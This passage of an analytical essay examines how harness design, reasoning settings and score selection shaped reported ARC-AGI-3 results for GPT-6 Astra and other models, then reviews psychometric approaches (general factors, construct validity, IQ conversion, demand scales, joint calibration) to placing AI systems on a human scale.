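| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

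The reasoning setting changes the score by about three points with the Provider Adapter and by 45 with the Standard harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort, so we can't subtract a fixed number of points from Astra's score to account for the harness.

In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in the reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of the reasoning is private and is lost.

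Astra probably scored well with the Standard harness partly because it takes good notes. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way it faces. Note-taking matters much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. People who play the games also have to remember what they have learned, but they don't lose every thought they fail to write down.

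### Fewer actions than the median person

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It was therefore more efficient than the typical person who completed a level. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has matched and surpassed human parity by the test's measure of action efficiency. That conclusion is reasonable for Astra with that harness. It is based on the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.

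ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could finish. Given this finding, Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness probably reflects a mixture of levels it worked out and levels it didn't, rather than play at a fixed fraction of human efficiency.

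People are still far cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while human participants earned roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that most of this fee pays for people's time, and that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra used about half as many actions as people but cost about 27 times as much, so whether it is more efficient depends on whether we count actions or money.

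### OpenAI's 99.9% and the criticism of it

OpenAI writes in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's standard testing.

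In kibae's Hacker News thread about the launch, one reader calls this comparison "extremely misleading" and quotes OpenAI's own estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the newer harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage used the unfair one.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. The model and the harness both affect the score, and the model seems to matter more. If OpenAI's estimate for Sol is about right, replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points with the Standard harness and about 70 with the newer one. Changing only the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

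The estimate also shows that a ratio of two scores means little on its own. Sol's score is 12% of Astra's if both use the Standard harness, about 30% if both use the newer one, and 8% in OpenAI's table. Changing the harness can more than double this ratio, so it could also more than double a model's share of a human score.

OpenAI's number also changed before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the draft for journalists gave 98.6% and the live post 99.99%. OpenAI told her that such adjustments are normal. The draft may have used the score at maximum effort, and the live post the score at high effort. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, and OpenAI says in its post that it reports the best score from any effort level.

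Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy spoke to Forlini about "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. The 99.9% is the best score from six settings, but the average is 98.3%, so choosing the best makes little difference. It would matter more for the Standard harness, where the best score is 62.7% and the average is about 45%.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. This is a change from April, when *ARC-AGI-3* ruled out any harness for official scores. Chollet had already relaxed his position in July, when he called different settings for different developers "a potential parity issue" but accepted them if testers clearly report the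 settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize leaderboard now distinguishes the two harnesses.

ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but doesn't claim it is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. That reservation would apply even to a score of 100% with either harness.

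### NVIDIA's AVO and a harness from Duke University

A harness can also do more than preserve a model's memory. NVIDIA originally built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO stores what it has learned outside the model, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100%, while Opus 5 scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test.

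The 70-point difference doesn't measure what AVO adds, as NVIDIA warns. ARC Prize used the semi-private games, which are harder, and a different reasoning setting. Sol's results give a rough idea of how much the games matter. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If Opus 5 did better on the public games in the same proportion, its 30% would become about 51%, and the large gap that remained would have to come from AVO and the reasoning setting. But anyone can study the public games, and the Foundation has published recordings of people playing them, so only a test on private games could show how much of AVO's success carries over to new ones.

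NVIDIA argues that AVO is a general system because the same agent worked on two very different problems, with only the tools and evaluation changed. This is a fair point, though NVIDIA took several ideas for the game interface from VISTA, another system for playing ARC-AGI-3.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* goes further than NVIDIA. It compares the 99.95% Opus 5 scored with Strands' harness to the model's official 30.16%, and concludes that a lot of "intelligence gets left on the table without a harness". That would follow only if both scores came from the same games and the harness supplied none of the intelligence.

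A harness can supply part of the solution, depending on what its designers put into it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, then one to predict how the guards moved. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human participants had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote these programs during the game, so they are better evidence of its own ability than strategies a person had written in advance.

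The Foundation's main evidence against specially built harnesses comes from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and the Foundation then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The Duke University harness let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves and frames. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game tr87, but scored 0.0% both with and without it on bp35.

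Both games were new to the researchers, because tr87 wasn't one of the three they had worked with. The Decoder nonetheless reported the results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The Foundation concludes that success with such harnesses on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the two results better fit the weaker conclusion that the harness helped with some new games and not others.

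Difficulty may explain part of the contrast, because six of 12 people completed tr87 but only two of 14 completed bp35. Difficulty can't easily explain all of the contrast, because the ten best players of bp35 all finished at least six of its nine levels, while Opus 4.6 scored zero.

### What scores below 1% showed

LeGris and colleagues distinguished between people's performance and their competence. The same distinction applies to models, and the Opus 4.6 experiment shows why it matters for low scores. A chess player who forgot their plan after each move would play badly, but we could infer little from the losses about how well they understood chess.

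A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when capable models often fail too. Suppose that when models lose their reasoning after each move, those able to work out new games fail 90% of them and other models fail 99%. One failure then multiplies the odds that a model lacks the ability by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. If models kept their reasoning, and capable ones failed only 20% of the games while others still failed 99%, one failure would multiply the odds by about five.

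In spring 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. When it published its human results, ARC Prize cited the dataset as proof that we do not yet have AGI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a model that can't learn these games isn't AGI if people can learn them, whatever else it can do. This argument doesn't require reading the score as a share of human fluid reasoning. The human data are good evidence that people can learn the games, since at least two untrained people completed each one. But the data contain no evidence about why the models failed, and the argument works only if they lacked the ability to learn the games.

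In at least one game, the official set-up made a spring model look less able than it was. Opus 4.6 got almost full marks on the tr87 variant once it could search its own history. Sol's results suggest the problem was wider, although Sol is a later model and OpenAI published no similar comparison for GPT-5.5, which had scored about 0.4%. A score below 1% therefore showed that these models played the games very inefficiently, or not at all, with that harness, but not that they could do almost nothing in a new game.

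The Foundation's conclusion was probably still right. Better access to its history didn't help Opus 4.6 on bp35. Even Sol, with its reasoning retained, scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. But that gap of about 10 points is much smaller than a reader would expect from comparing the official 7.8% with the "100%" for people.

### Did people and models get the same information?

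Some critics blamed the low scores on the missing harness and the very basic prompt. ARC Prize maintains that people and models "received identical information". Both got the same short prompt and a list of available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. According to The Decoder, Chollet added that a general intelligence should be able to handle any new task by itself. Ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so he sees no reason AGI should need handcrafted prompts.

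Chollet's reply is a stronger argument against a harness full of hints about the games than against retained reasoning, which contains no hints and which OpenAI's models use for ordinary work. Chollet also thinks people must either believe that a true AGI will eventually solve the games or see AI as an automation tool that will always need human help with new tasks. But someone can believe the first and still think that the way a particular test was run kept a model from showing part of what it could do.

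ARC Prize's claim that people and models had identical information may be true of what each was told at the start. During the game, though, people kept their own thoughts from move to move, while the models lost theirs unless they wrote them down. The models could consult an exact record of their recent moves, which gave them an advantage over the human participants, who had no scratch pad. People saw the games on a screen, and the models received each frame as text.

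Astra's 62.7% is the best evidence for ARC Prize's side, since it shows that a model can finish many of the games relying only on its notes. How well people would do in the same position is still unknown. Testers could find out with a relay, in which a new person takes over after every move with only the record of moves and earlier players' notes. If people still completed most of the games they now complete, the models' low scores in spring would be much stronger evidence of a gap in ability. If the relay teams also scored close to zero, the models' low scores would mainly reflect the loss of memory.

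## Can several tests together place a system on a human scale?

Several tests together can show which AI models are generally stronger and what each one is good at. They can't by themselves place a model on a human scale, because people have to be on the same scale and a score has to mean the same thing for people and models. No proposal has yet shown that it does, though some come closer than others.

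The best argument for reading benchmark scores as a measure of general capability starts with how people perform on mental tests. Someone who does well on one test tends to do well on others, even if the tests look nothing alike. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Across AI models, benchmark scores correlate even more strongly. If the model that leads on one benchmark usually leads on the rest, a handful of scores might be enough to estimate its overall capability.

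### Stronger correlations than in people

The early finding comes from Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies and withdrawn models, which left 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests of fluid reasoning, subject knowledge, mathematical knowledge or reading. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73.

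Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for correlations like these. With a single factor *g*, the model is

score on test *j* = *λⱼ* · *g* + a part specific to test *j*

where *λⱼ*, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.64. In Ilić and Gignac's data the average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and the factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

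Some of this extra strength comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are more reliable than a person's. The average correlation fell to 0.63 on the six shortest tests. None of the 12 tests was spatial, so they also had more in common than the tests in a full human battery.

The evidence on fluid reasoning is weak. In HellaSwag, one of the three tests grouped under fluid reasoning, the system reads a description of a scene and chooses among four continuations. In one item, a woman with a bucket is chasing a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right answer is that she gets the dog wet, then it runs away again. The other two tests are mathematics problems. The three tests correlated with one another at 0.45, 0.58 and 0.62, all below the average for the 12 tests, while HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test. On Cronbach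 and Meehl's approach, the theory that these three tests share an ability of their own has failed its first prediction.

Ilić and Gignac call their measures of fluid reasoning "at best, acceptable" and note that none used matrix problems. They found no separate factor for fluid reasoning. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skills and knowledge the models acquired in training.

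### Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning?

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its scores agree less with those of tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because answer formatting distorted the results, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

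Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly to one another, but knowledge benchmarks produced much the same rankings. Except for summarisation, rankings from two benchmarks with different capability labels were often as similar as those from two with the same label.

The researchers also tried to predict individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every model either one ability for both or a separate ability for each, then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised this chance by an average of only 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since separate abilities raised the chance by 0.062 when they paired tests of whether models refuse harmful requests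 with tests of whether models wrongly refuse harmless ones.

Benchmarks agree partly because they share a format. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that another language model judged.

A benchmark's label can also be misleading. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks.

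In people, Raven's matrices agree more closely with other tests of fluid reasoning than with tests of verbal ability, which gives psychologists some evidence that the test measures something narrower than being good at tests. There is no such evidence for the AI benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may reflect whatever also makes models know more. But the study doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in models, because the researchers didn't first adjust for the tendency of some models to do better on everything, which could hide a smaller difference between the two.

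### What produces a common factor?

A common factor across models need not be an ability that any of them has. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all correlate because older children have bigger feet, know more words and run faster. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor, but no child has a single ability that produces all three.

Model size could have the same effect as age. Suppose models use completely separate mechanisms for 12 tests, and scores on each test correlate with size at 0.85. If the scores have nothing else in common, any two tests will correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, almost exactly what Ilić and Gignac found. In their data, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at only 0.54, or 0.62 by rank, so size can't be the whole explanation. Training could explain much of the rest, because better training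 data and methods tend to raise a model's scores on many tests together.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied how size affected the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark with topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different question groups was 0.64. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the groups shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

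He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In his preferred analysis, which lets size influence several capabilities, the largest factor accounts for only 41% of the shared variance and the next for 36%. But he also transformed the scores in that analysis, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of the percentage scale. When he used the transformed scores without including size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the general factor, and adding size made little difference.

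Kearns also used his capability estimates to predict scores on tasks he had held back. His predictions were more accurate than a rival method's on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.48 that remained after he removed the effect of model size is about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people. Something other than parameter count therefore makes some models better at tasks in general. It might be a general ability, better training, or both.

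Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores.

The average correlation was 0.79. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences on that factor. Removing the trend over time lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true change could be zero. As Zhu points out, newer models are better in many ways, so the trend includes real progress.

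Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service, measure something separate. They didn't form their own factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. In a second test, Zhu held back one of these benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. One number captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them. Three factors had no advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods were also less accurate.

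The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people doesn't by itself describe a process within any one person. The factor accounts for differences between people, so if everyone reasoned equally well, it would have nothing to account for, even though people would still be reasoning. Likewise, if every tested model were a copy of GPT-6 Astra, there would be no common factor, but Astra's abilities would be unchanged. Showing that a factor corresponds to something inside a model would take other evidence, such as experiments that alter the model's internal states.

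A factor also applies only to the kinds of system whose scores produced it. These studies covered language models, which tend to do well on other tests if they do well on one. TRM, the tiny network that solves grid puzzles, isn't a language model, so using these correlations to predict its verbal reasoning from its ARC score would give a badly wrong answer.

### ARC as a signal of new kinds of AI

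A score can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what ability it measures. ARC Prize claims that its tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and of coding agents, which write and run programs to complete tasks.

The claim is more convincing for reasoning models. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, far more than ordinary language models had managed, and the change proved important over the following year. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. ARC-AGI-1 was therefore a good measure of how much had changed, but it didn't give advance warning.

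A useful signal should also appear only when a new kind of general system arrives. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1. A search through grid operations had reached 40% on the private tasks in 2024, and TRM later reached 44.6% on the public ones, though neither was a new kind of general system. A threshold of 40% would have missed R1 and raised two false alarms. ARC Prize could reply that it meant scores by general-purpose models, which would exclude the two false alarms, but the threshold would still miss R1.

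The claim about coding agents is harder to check because their arrival has no clear date. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, as coding agents were improving, but so did scores on many other tests. The average correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, so almost any benchmark on which scores could still rise could have seemed to signal the same change.

Two successes that ARC Prize picked out afterwards are therefore modest evidence of predictive value. A better test would be to write down in advance how well a system with a given score on the next ARC test should do at other work, then check whether these predictions are more accurate than those based on an average of existing benchmarks. If they were, the score would be worth watching, but that wouldn't show that it measures an amount of intelligence.

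### IQ scores for chatbots

An IQ score at least refers to people. To give a chatbot one, a tester puts the questions of an IQ test to it, counts the right answers, and converts the total using results from a sample of people:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − people's average) / standard deviation

An IQ score expresses a test-taker's rank among people in points. Suppose people average 20 out of 36 on a test, with a standard deviation of 6. A chatbot that gets 32 right is two standard deviations above average, so its IQ is 130, which means it has outscored about 98% of people.

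Reading the chatbot's IQ as a rank in reasoning assumes measurement invariance between people and chatbots, meaning that a chatbot and a person who reason equally well would have the same expected score. Practice on similar puzzles would break this assumption. If practice gave the chatbot six correct answers it would otherwise have missed, its IQ without practice would be 115, ahead of 84% of people instead of 98%. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, warn that tests made for people are usually short and that their questions, or very similar ones, have probably appeared in models' training data.

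Time limits also complicate the comparison. They make a test harder for people partly because people differ in how fast they think. According to Jo and Wilson, a model's response time often depends more on hardware and network delays than on its ability. A tester who ignores the time limit gives the model a different test from the one people took, but one who enforces it may be measuring the speed of the model's servers.

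Combining several tests into one IQ score also assumes a human pattern of abilities. If two tests correlate at 0.5 in people, a chatbot that scores two standard deviations above the human average on one and two below on the other gets a combined IQ of 100, the same as a typical person. But only about one person in 30,000 would have a gap that large in the same direction. We can use a person's IQ of 100 to predict roughly how they would score on each test, but the same prediction for the chatbot would be wrong on both.

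New questions would help with the problem of practice. Ilić and Gignac report that after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write a unique set of IQ tests for computers. In the harder version of his challenge, the developers couldn't add data or algorithms to suit the tests, so the computer would have to organise the information itself. These conditions would make memorised answers much less likely. The tests would still have to be equally fair to people and computers, which new questions alone don't guarantee.

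### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by rating the questions rather than comparing those who answer them. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, from 0 (the question doesn't involve it) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains.

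In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? This question might be rated level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. A language model applied rubrics for abilities like these to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

To measure an AI system, testers plot how often it succeeds at each level of a demand and find where its success breaks down. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they succeeded on 85% of their attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar. Adding easy puzzles to a test would raise a system's percentage, but it shouldn't raise the level at which the system starts to fail.

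The result is a level for each ability. A system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a question that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. An average would not show this, since the system's average level is 2.25 and the question's is 1.25.

The rating for volume also distinguishes tasks that are hard because they involve more work from tasks that are hard because they require more ability. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. Such a rating could help interpret scores on ARC-AGI-2, where longer chains of steps may explain much of the drop from ARC-AGI-1.

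Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the comparison methods did, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Such predictions are better evidence that results carry over to other tasks than a high average on one benchmark is. They also found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning before answering improved logic, abstraction and the understanding of other people. Rating individual questions therefore seems to let researchers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, even though whole benchmarks with those labels rank models in much the same way, possibly because many benchmarks mix the two.

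The same approach could cover fluid reasoning more fully than ARC does. The scales in *Scales++* (2025) include abstraction, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning, which are close to fluid reasoning's three narrow abilities. GPT-4o rated each question in that paper from 0 to 5.

A level still isn't an amount of ability. We could say that a system at level 4 has twice the ability of one at level 2 only if we knew that the scale had a true zero and equal steps. Level 0 looks like a true zero, because it means that a question makes no demand, but a clear description of each level doesn't show that the steps are equal.

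The scales also assume that the same features make questions hard for people and machines, which is often false. Most adults can count how far apart two letters are in a list, but GPT-4 usually got this wrong with shuffled alphabets. A rater would probably put that task at a low level, and the model's failures would then look like random slips on easy questions. Prunty and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a language model rates the questions used to test language models. They reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that such ratings agree well with experts' own. This is a good reason to think the ratings are consistent, but a rating that every expert accepts could still be wrong about how hard a question is for a model.

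### Profiles set against the human population

Prunty and colleagues tie levels like these more closely to what people can do. They chose 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, self-control, spatial understanding and communication, and used them to profile six AI systems. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. If these descriptions are accurate, a system's level on each capability also shows roughly where it would rank among people.

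The descriptions are estimates, however. The researchers say they were guided "intuitively" by how many people would reach each level. They suggest people could take selected questions from the same collection, but they profiled only AI systems. Until a representative sample of adults takes the questions, nobody will know whether level 4 in memory is as rare as level 4 in communication.

Levels based on shares of the population also needn't be equally spaced in ability. Suppose 90%, 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of adults could meet levels 1 to 5. If ability follows a bell curve, levels 1 and 2 would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart, but levels 4 and 5 only about 0.8.

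A fully normed profile would replace these estimates with percentiles. A system might outscore 95% of adults in verbal deduction, 60% in finding rules and 5% in adapting when the rules change. The average, 53%, would suggest a typical person and hide the differences between the three results. Prunty and colleagues found that the AI systems they studied differed more across capabilities than across model families, so averaging even a carefully normed profile would leave out much of the important information.

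A percentile ranks a system against the adults the testers recruited, so it depends on who those adults were and stops being informative once the system beats all of them. Each ability's percentile also requires that the test measure that ability in the same way in people and in the system (measurement invariance). A system's percentile for finding rules might be valid even if its percentile for understanding other people comes from having seen similar stories in training.

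### People and machines on the same questions

Joint calibration would test invariance directly. Testers would give many people and many AI systems the same questions, then use a model such as the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They would estimate the difficulties separately for people and AI systems. If the differences in difficulty between questions are the same for both groups, testers can place people and AI systems on one scale.

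Lewis and Mitchell's number puzzles show what happens when they aren't. Each puzzle had an empty cell to fill in, either in the usual corner or in a random position. The last column converts the scores into Rasch units, treating people as a single test-taker with their average score.

| Position of the empty cell | GPT-4 | People | GPT-4's ability minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right corner | 81% | 72% | +0.5 |
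| Random | 48% | 77% | −1.3 |

GPT-4 is above people on one version and well below them on the other. Averaging the two would put it 0.4 units below people, but that figure would change with the mix of puzzles and wouldn't predict either result. The puzzles' relative difficulty is different for GPT-4 than for people, so they can't all be placed on a common scale.

Testers could link people and machines using only the questions that work the same way for both. If 60 out of 100 questions passed, the link would support comparisons on problems like those 60. But the other 40 might be the ones where people and machines reason differently, and removing them would then make the two groups look more alike than they are. Michell's complaint about test makers who discard items that fit badly would apply here too.

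Jo and Wilson suggest writing the causes of such differences into the model. In a simple version, a system's result on question *i* is

*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + *εᵢ*

Here *θᵢ* is its capability on the question and *εᵢ* is random error. The terms between them are the effects of the question's wording (*s*), the model's settings (*r*) and the surrounding context (*g*). If a question has only one wording, testers can't tell whether the model was confused by the wording or couldn't solve the problem. They would need to try several natural wordings and assume that the effects average out to zero. They would also have to give people the same variants, since wording can affect people's answers too.

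Even if several tests together could place a system on a human scale, the scale would have no true zero. So it could support a claim that the system is level with a typical adult, or ahead of nine adults in ten, but not that it has 85% of an adult's ability.

A single scale may also be the wrong model. Jo and Wilson describe an alternative in which a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. Solving 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. The model also allows for slips and lucky guesses. A person and a system could then have the same number of skills but different ones, and neither would rank higher.
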